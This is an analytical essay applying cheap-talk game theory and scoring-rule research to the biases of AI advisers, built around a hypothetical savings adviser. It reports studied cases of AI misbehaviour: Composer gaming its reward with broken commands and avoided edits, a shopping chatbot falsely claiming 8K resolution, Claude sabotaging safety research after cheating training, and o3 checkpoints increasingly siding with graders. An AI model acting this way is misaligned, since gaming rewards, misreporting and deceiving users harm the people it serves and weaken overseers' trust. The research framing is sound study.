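We can still treat b as given once we know the user's profile and the conversation so far, and that is enough to predict the next answer. But there is then a separate b for each user at each moment, and it depends on a history that the user supplied. She may also notice that hinting at the figure she hopes for changes the figure she gets, and begin to choose her hints accordingly. Crawford and Sobel's game can't represent this because its receiver never speaks.

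### A game with a stage before the talk

Antić and Persico (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, work out what happens when the parties' own choices determine the conflict between them. One of their examples is a company with two large shareholders. One of them knows how promising an investment is, and the other decides how much to invest. An investor with a larger stake bears more of the risk and prefers to invest less, so the shares that each has bought determine how far they disagree. The game runs as follows:

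1. Each party i obtains a quantity hᵢ, for example of shares, at a cost. Everyone can see these quantities.
2. The sender learns the state θ and sends a message.
3. The receiver chooses an action a.
4. The parties receive their payoffs.

Before costs, party i's payoff is U(a, qᵢ(hᵢ), θ). (Antić and Persico themselves write θ for the quantity and ω for the state.) The function qᵢ converts what the party holds into what it wants, and the two parties agree on the best action when their values of q are equal. In the quadratic example,

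U = −(a − θ + qᵢ)², where qᵢ is a fixed starting value plus hᵢ

Party i's favourite action is θ − qᵢ, so the sender's favourite exceeds the receiver's by

b = q_R − q_S

where R stands for the receiver and S for the sender. The whole first stage therefore leaves behind a single number, and the second stage is Crawford and Sobel's game with that number as its bias. This supports the frozen-weights defence. The analysis of the conversation does not need b to have come from outside, provided that b is settled and both parties know it before the talk begins.

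The comparison with training is looser in one respect, because the parties in Antić and Persico's model choose their holdings deliberately and foresee the conversation that will follow. The model can represent a developer deciding how much misalignment to remove, but not raters who unintentionally make the trained model less aligned.

### What alignment is worth

Consider first an equilibrium with a fixed number of cells, N. The receiver's expected loss is

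1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The bias enters the receiver's payoff only as a square, so when b is near 0, reducing it slightly barely helps her, and at b = 0 her willingness to pay for more alignment is zero. Antić and Persico prove this for a broader class of payoffs. A slight misalignment affects the receiver by moving the boundaries between cells. At each boundary the sender is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions. If the receiver has the same preferences, she is indifferent there too, so she loses almost nothing when the boundary moves a little. The result holds even if N is small and the sender conveys little.

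The answer changes if N is allowed to rise as b falls, as it does when the parties always play the equilibrium with the most cells. For small b, the condition N(N − 1) < 1/(2b) then makes N² roughly 1/(2b). Each of the two terms in the formula is then about b/6, so the receiver's loss is roughly b/3. The exact losses at b = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12 are 0.0033, 0.0132 and 0.0352, and the approximation gives 0.0033, 0.0133 and 0.04. Reducing a small bias further therefore lowers the loss by about a third of a unit per unit of bias, all the way to zero bias, so the loss has a kink at perfect alignment, where the fixed-N curve is flat.

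In Antić and Persico's game, the receiver buys shares to bring her own preferences closer to the sender's, whereas a developer changes the sender's preferences. With quadratic payoffs, the receiver's loss depends only on the size of the bias b, so the calculation is the same in both cases.

### Training all the way or not at all

At larger values of b, (b − b²)/3 is a closer approximation to the loss. By this approximation, removing a little bias reduces the loss by (1 − 2b)/3 per unit, which is about 0.25 at b = 0.12 and 0.33 near zero. Each reduction therefore makes the next one slightly more valuable. If every unit takes the same effort to remove, a principal who acts for the receiver has no reason to remove only part of the bias.

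For example, suppose the savings adviser starts at b = 0.12 and training costs 0.28 per unit of bias removed, measured in the same units as the user's loss. Training it down to 0.06 costs 0.0168 but reduces her loss by only 0.0164, so it is not worth doing. Training it down to zero is worth doing, because it costs 0.0336 and reduces her loss by 0.0352. The effect is more extreme for a badly misaligned adviser. Going from b = 0.5 to b = 0.25 does not benefit the user, because only babbling is possible at either value.

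The exact loss is less smooth than the approximation, which allows small exceptions. At b = 0.04, the principal does best to train fully if the cost per unit is below about 0.32, and not to train at all if it is above 0.40. In between, she does best to reduce the bias slightly. At a cost of 0.35, the best choice is b = 0.035, which leaves the adviser with four cells, the same number as before. Antić and Persico allow for such cases by stating that the receiver either reaches perfect alignment or ends up with about as much information as at one of the extremes of what she could buy.

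This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, that each unit of bias costs the same to remove, seems doubtful for language models, since a developer who has removed the obvious flattery may find the remaining bias harder to detect. If the cost is instead the square of the amount removed, a principal who starts at b = 0.2 stops at about 0.055. The second assumption is that the number of cells can grow without limit. An adviser that answers in a few stock phrases, such as "a small part" or "about half", cannot take advantage of an ever smaller bias. With at most five cells, the value of further alignment again falls to zero at b = 0. A principal who starts at b = 0.04 and faces a cost of 0.16 per unit then stops at 0.01, although the same cost would justify full training if the number of cells were unlimited.

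A principal may also use one instrument for two purposes. Antić and Persico consider a board that pays a chief executive in shares, both to align the executive's interests with its own and to encourage effort. The best contract generally gives the executive more shares than honest communication would require. The executive then bears so much risk that they become more cautious than the board and misreport to it. A developer may face a similar trade-off when the same reward has to make a model honest and also diligent or popular.

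### Alignment that the receiver cannot see

All of this assumes that the receiver observes b. Antić and Persico show that the incentive to align is weaker if the parties choose their holdings in secret. A sender that secretly moves closer to the receiver's preferences gets no better response, because the receiver interprets its messages as before. The sender can adjust its messages, but a small adjustment gains it almost nothing, since it was already indifferent at the boundaries between messages. It is left with the direct effect of the change on its payoff and loses the strategic benefit of having the receiver trust finer distinctions.

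Suppose the developer completely removes the savings adviser's bias of 0.04 but the user doesn't know, so she responds to the four messages as before. The adviser now sends whichever message brings her closest to θ, and the boundaries between messages move up by 0.04. Her expected loss falls from 0.0132 to 0.0120. If she had known about the change and both had switched to the most informative equilibrium, her expected loss would have fallen to zero, so secret training achieves about 9% of the possible gain.

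A developer that cannot show users how well it has aligned a model therefore has less reason to align it. Bergemann and colleagues reach a related conclusion in their model. They call a designer's average belief about b "mean-alignment" and use "interpretability" for how little uncertainty surrounds that belief. The two are complements, so improving one makes the other more valuable. How receivers respond to uncertainty about b is a larger problem, but their response already affects how much alignment anyone will pay for.

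### When receivers change, the next model changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against using relationships observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people adapt to the new policy and the old relationships may no longer hold. The same warning applies to advice from a model that learns from its users.

Suppose a regulator considers giving the savings adviser's users a tool for checking more of its reasoning. An analyst who holds the divergence fixed will count one benefit, that users know more when they decide. But the same users rate the answers, so the tool also affects how the next version is trained. In the illustration of the partly checking rater, the weight w rises with how much she can check, and the adviser aimed at 0.80 when the wise share was 0.9. If the tool raises w from 0.75 to 0.9, the next version aims at 0.86, an improvement the analyst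 has not counted.

Policies that increase trust can have the opposite effect. If the regulator certifies that the adviser's divergence is small, users may reasonably check less carefully. If w fell to 0.5, the next version's target would be 0.70 instead of 0.80, and the certificate would no longer be accurate. Teaching users to discount encouraging figures could also backfire, because training on their ratings may push the figures up over successive rounds.

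Cursor's experience training Composer shows that a model's behaviour can depend directly on how its answers are scored. Composer has to issue commands to other software, such as an instruction to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples in which such a command was invalid, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. When Cursor began to count these examples as failures, that advantage disappeared. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Measurements of either habit under the old scoring would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour under the new one. Jackson and colleagues do not report a controlled comparison for either change, but they do identify how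 each habit benefited the model's score.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with automated judges provides a controlled comparison, because only the judge's instructions differed within each pair of models. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. A change in how the grader judges can therefore take time to have its full effect.

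The parameter b can still help predict the effects of a policy. The divergence stays fixed until the next round of training, and any part that comes from old pretraining text will not respond to what present users do. For longer forecasts, economists who accepted Lucas's point usually tried to model the things that a policy does not change. For an adviser, these might include users' prior beliefs, how hard it is to check an answer and how strongly the developer optimises. The analyst would then derive the divergence from these under each policy, rather than measure it once and assume it stays the same.

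### Why comparing models does not test the theory

Cheap talk theory predicts that senders with a larger bias convey less. One could try to test this by measuring the divergence and informativeness of many models and looking for a negative correlation. Models vary widely enough for such a comparison. Among the 14 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement without any user profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

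Good feedback, from careful raters and reliable checks, makes a model flatter less and also get more facts right, so the correlation would appear even if no model behaved strategically. For example, two advisers might each state their best estimate plus a habitual exaggeration. One, trained on good feedback, exaggerates by 0.01, and its estimates have a mean squared error of 0.0033. The other, trained on poor feedback, exaggerates by 0.08, and its estimates have a mean squared error of 0.0263. A user who knows their habits can subtract the exaggeration, so the user's remaining loss is the mean squared error of the estimates. These losses match what Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts for b = 0.01 and b = 0.08, even though neither adviser withheld any information.

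The developer's choices add to the confounding, because developers in markets where accurate advice is especially valuable have more reason both to remove bias and to improve the model's knowledge. The confounding can also work against the theory. Training that makes a model more knowledgeable could also make it better at pleasing its raters, which would hide a real negative effect of bias on communication. Bergemann and colleagues allow for either relationship between capability and bias. If more capable systems are less biased, their designer can use evaluations to do as well as if it knew each system's capability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, evaluations don't help, and the designer does best by offering every system the same set of permitted actions.

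A better test varies the bias but keeps the sender's knowledge fixed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this by prompting the same model to advise at several levels of bias. They also cite Condorelli and colleagues (2024), who found that senders trained by reinforcement learning become less informative as bias increases. But an instructed bias may not work like a learned divergence, so researchers could instead train copies of a single model under different graders, check that the copies still know the same facts, and measure how much each reveals. They could also look at the form of the advice, since the two exaggerating advisers would give a slightly different figure for every estimate, whereas a strategic sender would use a few broad categories that widen in the direction of its bias.

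## Whether rewarding accuracy or outcomes removes the bias

If rewarding users' approval draws the savings adviser away from the wise figure, the developer could instead reward it for forecasts that come true or for users ending up better off. Either reward can still give the adviser a reason to mislead, so the bias parameter b may not be zero even though neither reward favours a particular action. The resulting divergence is also seldom constant.

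### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster can expect no higher payment than the one it gets by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less in expectation. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, from 1950. It charges the forecaster (f − y)², where f is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p expects to lose

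p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster can change it only by affecting the event. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects to lose 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.25 by forecasting 90%.

A score of this kind would solve Crawford and Sobel's problem if the developer could eventually observe the state θ. The message would no longer be cheap talk, because the sender's payoff would depend on it directly. A sender whose only payoff is a loss of (m − θ)² for reporting m does best by reporting θ.

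Even an adviser with a remaining interest in the user's action could then convey everything it knows. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care about both their score and the decision. For example, suppose the savings adviser weighs its score equally with its old payoff, in which b = 0.04. If reports may exceed 1, then in one equilibrium the adviser reports θ + 0.04, and the user, who knows b, subtracts 0.04 and invests exactly θ. A higher report would bring her action closer to the adviser's ideal, but the extra penalty for inaccuracy would cancel the gain. Boutilier's remedy was to compensate the expert for decisions it dislikes, so that it has no reason to distort its forecast.

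But nobody observes the wise share. The user invests one amount, and at best the developer learns how that investment turned out.

### When the forecast decides what the developer can score

Suppose the user will open one of two businesses. Option A, a café, would succeed with probability 0.6, and option B, a bookshop, with probability 0.1. Only the adviser knows these probabilities. The user opens whichever business the adviser rates as more likely to succeed, and the developer scores the forecast for that business using the Brier score. The other business never opens, so there is no outcome to score its forecast against.

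| Adviser's forecasts for A and B | She opens | Adviser's expected loss | Her chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.10 (honest) | A | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 (talks A down) | B | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 (talks B up) | B | 0.39 | 0.1 |

The adviser does best by understating the café's chances. The lie doesn't lower its score, since no one will find out how the café would have done, and the bookshop's failure is easy to predict. Overstating the bookshop's chances would also steer her there, but the developer would then score the false forecast. An auditor who compared the adviser's forecasts with what happened would find nothing wrong in the second row, because one in ten of the bookshops would succeed, as forecast.

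With honest forecasts for whichever option she takes, the difference between the adviser's expected losses on A and B is

p_A(1 − p_A) − p_B(1 − p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − p_A − p_B)

If A is the better option, the adviser therefore prefers B exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Its preference matches the user's when both businesses are likely to succeed and is the opposite when both are likely to fail. Although the reward treats the two businesses alike, the resulting divergence depends on the state and sometimes disappears, so no single value of b describes it.

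Othman and Sandholm (2010) discovered the problem, using options with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. They proved that if the receiver always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that she gets both her preferred option and an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule is one that doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved more broadly that if the forecast can influence the choice in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honesty even about the option the receiver takes. Their proof uses a receiver who responds to honest forecasts by picking the option that is harder to predict, so the forecaster has to lie to get the easier one.

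*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) traces the problem to the receiver's own interests. When she can choose how to act on forecasts, the decision rule that maximises her welfare makes a proper score improper. A user who chose between the café and the bookshop by tossing a coin would get honest forecasts but gain nothing from them.

Besides being predictable, an option can also attract a forecaster because she can improve on the existing forecast for it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power using a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, where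 she has improved nothing, and she earns zero. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Forecasts that bring about their own outcomes

A public forecast can also change an event through many people's reactions. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money partly because of what they read, so if the forecast is p, the actual probability of a run is

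g(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if it equals g(p), the actual probability of a run once p is reported. This is true of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Someone who cares about the bank would want the system to report 0.1. Under the Brier score, however, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09, and the system can get a lower loss by reporting that a run is certain. The actual probability then rises to 0.946, and the expected loss falls to 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and also makes a run about as likely as the system can make it.

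The bank example illustrates a wider problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly accurate unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. A principal who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a score that makes the error as small as she likes for events with two possible outcomes, but not for events with three or more.

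One way to take the influence out of a forecast is to make it conditional. Boeken and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of many cases can lead to restrictions that prevent them, so no unconditional forecast comes true. An adviser can still say correctly how many cases to expect with restrictions and how many without, provided the forecast affects cases only through the policy. But someone then has to choose a policy based on the two forecasts, which is the same situation as with the café and the bookshop.

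### Repairing the accuracy reward

The user can make honesty the adviser's best strategy by sometimes acting against its advice. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that, apart from some negligible exceptions, honesty about every option is strictly best only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The developer then divides the score for the chosen option by its chance of being chosen. Suppose the user opens the business with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and the developer multiplies the loss by 20 whenever the unlikely choice comes up. The adviser's expected loss is now the sum of its losses on both businesses, whichever one the user is more likely to open. If the adviser is honest, that loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and forecasting 0.05 for the café adds 0.30.

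This lowers the user's chance of success slightly, from 0.6 to 0.575, and one user in twenty opens a bookshop that the adviser predicts will fail. Few people would accept that risk to their savings to keep a chatbot honest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that decision makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that making the unlikely choices rarer requires more training data.

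Another repair uses the fact that a deployed adviser has many users. The gain from steering comes from the term p(1 − p), so Boeken and colleagues propose charging only for the avoidable error, (f − p)². The developer doesn't know p but can estimate it from n similar users who took the same option. If a fraction q of them succeeded, it charges

(q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

where the second term corrects for luck in a small sample. The correction is right on average with as few as two users per option. An honest forecast for either business now has an expected charge of zero, so the adviser gains nothing by sending users to the bookshop. It loses nothing by doing so either, because the café's forecast still goes unscored. If training has left it with even a slight preference for the bookshop, this reward will not correct it.

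Hudson's own solution is to make two advisers compete. Each forecasts both options, and its score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the user to the bookshop no longer helps an adviser, because it makes forecasting easier for both by the same amount. Suppose one adviser falsely puts the café's chances at 0.05, the other honestly says 0.6, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each option. She opens the café, and the dishonest adviser scores 0.30 less than the honest one on average. Hudson proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules like this one guarantee that the user chooses her best option and gets an honest forecast for it. He concludes that a developer is very unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

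He also tested the idea on small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training accounted for how each forecast affected the decision. Under an ordinary accuracy objective, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's gains levelled off early. Under the zero-sum objective, the networks became more accurate about both, and the gains continued. Zero-sum training could also remove steering that a network had already learned. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and nobody has shown that the method works for a language model advising people. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a similar goal with a single forecaster by adding audits to the model, which allows a simple class of scoring rules to discourage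 manipulation.

### Paying by results

A more direct solution is to give the adviser a stake in the receiver's success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who follows an expert's recommendation and pays the expert according to the outcome. If the savings adviser holds a share that pays 1 when the receiver's business succeeds, it expects 0.6 from the café and 0.1 from the bookshop, so it recommends the café.

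To learn the café's chances as well, the principal can offer many small shares at prices rising from 0 to 1. The adviser buys every share priced below its estimate of success and stops there, so the number it buys reveals the estimate. In total, an adviser that reports r earns

ry − r²/2

where y is 1 if the business succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its expected earnings are highest when r equals the true probability p, and they come to p²/2. That is 0.18 for the café and 0.005 for the bookshop, so the adviser recommends the better business and states its chances correctly.

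Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from facts her decision doesn't affect, the principal can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected value to her. If she also rewards accuracy about something else, such as the spread of possible profits, the adviser will favour options whose profits are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution. If the principal knows that her options differ in value by at least some amount, she can add an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount without changing the recommendation. For the café and the bookshop, any bonus capped below 0.5 is safe. When the options are nearly equal, she can add almost no bonus.

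All of this requires the principal to state what she values in a form that someone can measure and base payments on. Hudson points out that this is difficult in general and can fail if the outcome changes what she wants or her ability to report it honestly.

### What outcomes can teach a model

A developer who wanted to reward the savings adviser by results might have to wait years for a small business to succeed or fail, far longer than the usual time between model updates. The developer would probably use an earlier sign of success, such as whether the business is still open after three months. But a business with more money is more likely to survive that long, so this proxy would reward the adviser for recommending larger investments, and the upward bias would return even though flattery was no longer the cause.

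Noise is also a problem, especially for small biases. With squared losses, a user who follows an adviser that aims 0.04 too high loses 0.0016 on average. If luck makes individual results vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, the developer would need about 125,000 users of this adviser and as many of an unbiased one to detect the difference at two standard errors. For an adviser that aims 0.16 too high, about 500 users of each would be enough. Outcome rewards can therefore correct large errors with modest amounts of data, but may leave small ones in place.

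Some recent methods use hindsight from the conversation itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages. If a user complains that she had asked for a yes or a no, for instance, the method compares the probability the model assigns to each piece of its answer before and after it sees the complaint. Pieces that become less likely count as mistakes. The signal arrives within seconds and needs no rating, but it covers only what the user noticed. A user who receives an encouraging figure for her café will probably say thank you, even if the figure is wrong.

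### Feedback after the fact

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran the most direct test of outcome-based feedback on advice. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation is a forecast of how well the advice will serve the user, and that the adviser can influence this forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets human feedback as a judgement that already includes expected outcomes and imagined alternatives. To address the problem, Liang and colleagues let raters see an outcome before they rate. They simulate the outcomes with a language model because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones is unethical.

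Their main setting was an online shop. The user needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or none. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user and rater and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between conversations for each setting. They trained small Llama models either on immediate ratings or on ratings made after the rater learned how the purchase turned out. They measured the user's true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

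Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. For example, the model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people, who rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

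| Human participants | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An immediate rating can be a poor measure of how well a chatbot serves its users. In the first row, participants rated the two chatbots about equally, although one left the average user worse off than if she had bought nothing.

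The method requires the outcome to be independent of what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues show in theory that the simulated outcomes can even come from the AI system's own model of the world, including its errors, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a prediction that its words don't affect. This independence is easy to achieve in a shop, where nothing the chatbot says changes whether a television has 8K resolution. The savings adviser's user is in a harder position. If her café fails after she invested too much, she can't learn from the failure what share would have been wise. She may also judge the advice using what the adviser told her earlier, for example that most cafés close through bad luck, in which case her hindsight contains some of the influence it was supposed to remove.

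Participants who bought nothing also received no further information in the second stage. If the chatbot had talked them out of buying a good product, neither they nor a developer using their ratings would find out.

### Advisers who want to look accurate

A human expert seldom works under a scoring rule. Her career depends on the opinion people form of her ability from her record. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who cares only about this opinion and not about the receiver's decision, so Crawford and Sobel's b is zero. The expert sees a signal about the state and sends a message. An evaluator later observes the state, compares it with the message, and updates the opinion of the expert's ability.

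In the simplest version there are two states, success and failure, and neither the expert nor the receiver knows how able the expert is. If the expert's signal is right 70% of the time on average, honest reporting is an equilibrium only when the prior probability of success is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the prior is 0.8 and the expert gets a bad signal, success still has a probability of about 0.63, so the expert has a better chance of looking able by predicting success. After a good signal the probability would be about 0.90, and the expert would also predict success. The receiver therefore hears the same message in both cases, though they might have invested much less at 0.63 than at 0.90.

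Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that when an expert's signals can vary continuously, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, when the evaluator believes the expert's reports, she shades them toward what everyone expected beforehand, because extreme predictions seem to come from bad information. In their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), they found that in a standard version of the model the expert sends at most two messages, which convey the direction of her information but not its strength.

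Here the advice is coarse even though there is no conflict over the action. So a researcher who finds that an AI adviser speaks in broad categories can't conclude from this alone that it has a positive b. The researcher would also have to check whether the categories widen in one direction.

People may be more honest than the theory predicts. *Looking into Crystal Balls* reports a laboratory experiment in which many participants reported truthfully even when that was not their best response. Evaluators also gave too much credit to messages that turned out to be right, which reduced the incentive to misreport.

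Reputation has a different effect when the advice determines whether anyone learns the truth. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, use the example of an adviser who warns an investor against a start-up. If the start-up goes unfunded, nobody will know whether the warning was right. In their model, more people act when the audience expects a good state, so the audience learns more about the state. An expert who privately thinks a doubtful project is good may still advise against it to avoid being tested. A high reputation can make this worse, because the audience follows a respected expert more closely and her warning therefore keeps more of the evidence from appearing. For some prior beliefs, a less respected expert can communicate credibly when a more respected one can't.

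This suggests that the savings adviser could also become biased toward caution. Users who hope to open a café give higher ratings for encouragement, but a developer who judges the adviser by the businesses that failed on its advice would reward it for telling people to keep their money in the bank.

### From an unbiased reward to an unbiased model

Suppose a developer found a reward with none of these faults. The model's learned objective could still differ from it.

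A score that would reward a forecaster for steering events doesn't necessarily produce a model that steers them. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if a developer repeatedly retrains a forecaster on the events that followed its last forecasts, and treats those events as unaffected by the forecasts, any forecast the process settles on is accurate. This training never rewards the model for the effects of its forecasts. Hudson lists ways steering could still appear: the model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, developers or markets might select models that happen to steer, a model trained on past data might generalise badly once it can influence events, or developers might adopt other training methods.

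A perfect reward can still leave a bias if the training cases cover too narrow a range. Suppose the savings adviser trains on thousands of past cases with a perfect reward, but the wise share to invest was below 0.3 in all of them. A model that learned to recommend the wise share would get the maximum reward, and so would one that learned to recommend the wise share but never more than 0.3. The second model's divergence β(θ) is zero in every training case but 0.3 − θ when the wise share θ exceeds 0.3, so it would tell a user who should invest 0.6 of her savings to invest only 0.3.

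There is limited but somewhat encouraging evidence that the benefits of a better reward carry over to new situations. Liang and colleagues tested their models, which had been trained on shopping tasks, on general benchmarks. On one test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667. Hindsight training had largely removed the incentive to please shoppers with false claims, but most of the model's original sycophancy remained.

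## Whether a trained model has preferences over outcomes

A better reward does not determine what the trained model will aim at, or whether it aims at anything. Crawford and Sobel's sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in each state. With a bias of b = 0.04 and a wise share of 0.50, the sender would rather the receiver invested 0.54 than 0.50, and 0.50 than 0.70. This ranking can't change with the wording of the question or with how the receiver is likely to respond, and it has to shift upward as the state rises. Under the theory, an adviser that meets these conditions has preferences over outcomes, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting.

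### Inference and incentives

Cheap talk theory makes claims about both how receivers interpret messages and how senders choose them. The receiver's best action is a = E[θ|m], the average of the states in which the sender would have sent message m. This formula doesn't depend on the sender's preferences, so it applies equally to a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore state it for any fixed sender strategy. The receiver needs only the link between states and messages in the cases she learned from to hold in her own case.

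The incentive conditions, which make each cell 4b longer than the last, require much more, because they assume that the sender compares actions. A sender that doesn't has no reason to put its boundaries where these conditions place them, or to have boundaries at all.

If the savings adviser merely has a habit of adding 0.04, a user who knows this can subtract it and lose nothing, although the theory with b = 0.04 puts her loss at 0.0132 or more. The theory can also understate the loss. Suppose another adviser has no upward tilt, but says "about a quarter" whenever the wise share is below half and "about three-quarters" otherwise. Its user loses 0.0208 on average, although the theory with b = 0 allows full honesty. In both cases the user can apply the inference formula to the messages she gets, but an analyst can't use it to predict those messages. The main attraction of b was that it let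 an analyst predict them from a single number.

One can test whether a sender has preferences over the receiver's actions by changing how the receiver responds to its advice. Suppose the wise share to invest is 0.50, and the user mentions that she always invests 0.10 less than advised. A sender that prefers her to invest 0.54 will now recommend 0.64, whereas one that adds 0.04 out of habit will still recommend 0.54. The test isn't decisive, because a model without such a preference could have learned from sales conversations to raise its figure when a customer mentions discounting it. An unfamiliar response rule, such as investing the square of the stated figure, would make a better test.

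### What training might produce

Researchers disagree about which kind of sender training produces. The account that best supports using b is that a model acquires goals about the world. If those goals concern what users do, b is a real property of the model and the incentive conditions apply. But a model could instead have the goal of getting users to return tomorrow. It would then care about this user's investment only insofar as it affected whether she came back, so it might exaggerate heavily to a user who was about to leave and not at all to a loyal one.

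If the model instead seeks reward, its divergence depends on what it believes about the grader. The same weights can therefore diverge differently in two conversations that suggest different graders.

Other researchers describe a trained model as a bundle of habits that particular contexts set off. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts a definition of a cognitive pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". The standard example is a system that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view, which it can do without wanting a clean room. The savings adviser might likewise produce warm phrasing whenever a user describes a long-held dream. An analyst could average the resulting errors and call the average b, but b would summarise past behaviour and would not apply to situations that set off different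 habits.

The last account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, treats the adviser as a character. According to this account, post-training refines one human-like persona, the Assistant, within the range of personas the model can already enact. Anthropic offers this as an explanation for why Claude, when trained to cheat on coding tasks, also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Claude had apparently learned what sort of person cheats. Good traits can spread in the same way. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour well outside the training domains.

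A persona, like a person, can care what others do, so Crawford and Sobel's conditions might hold for the persona even if they fail for the network that enacts it. The bias would then be one of several traits that change together. Training the adviser to be more cautious about cafés could also make it more cautious about medicine, and a prompt that elicits a different persona could replace the bias entirely.

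Each of these accounts can be true of the same model in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They therefore measure reward-seeking on a specified set of inputs and make no claim about the model as a whole.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

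Their experiment, run jointly by Apollo Research and OpenAI, is the most direct test of whether a trained model's aim depends on such beliefs. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the developer preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples of behaviour to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

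Setting the grader against another party solved a problem that had spoiled an earlier version. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents told it that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. A model that learned only the grader's preference could similarly infer that users shared it. With the two parties opposed, the measure for a behaviour f is

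grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation against one another in pairs over trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They took four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, each on about 9,200 documents, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average across the tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Choices between the other parties changed much less, so the shift was not just a general increase in responsiveness to authority.

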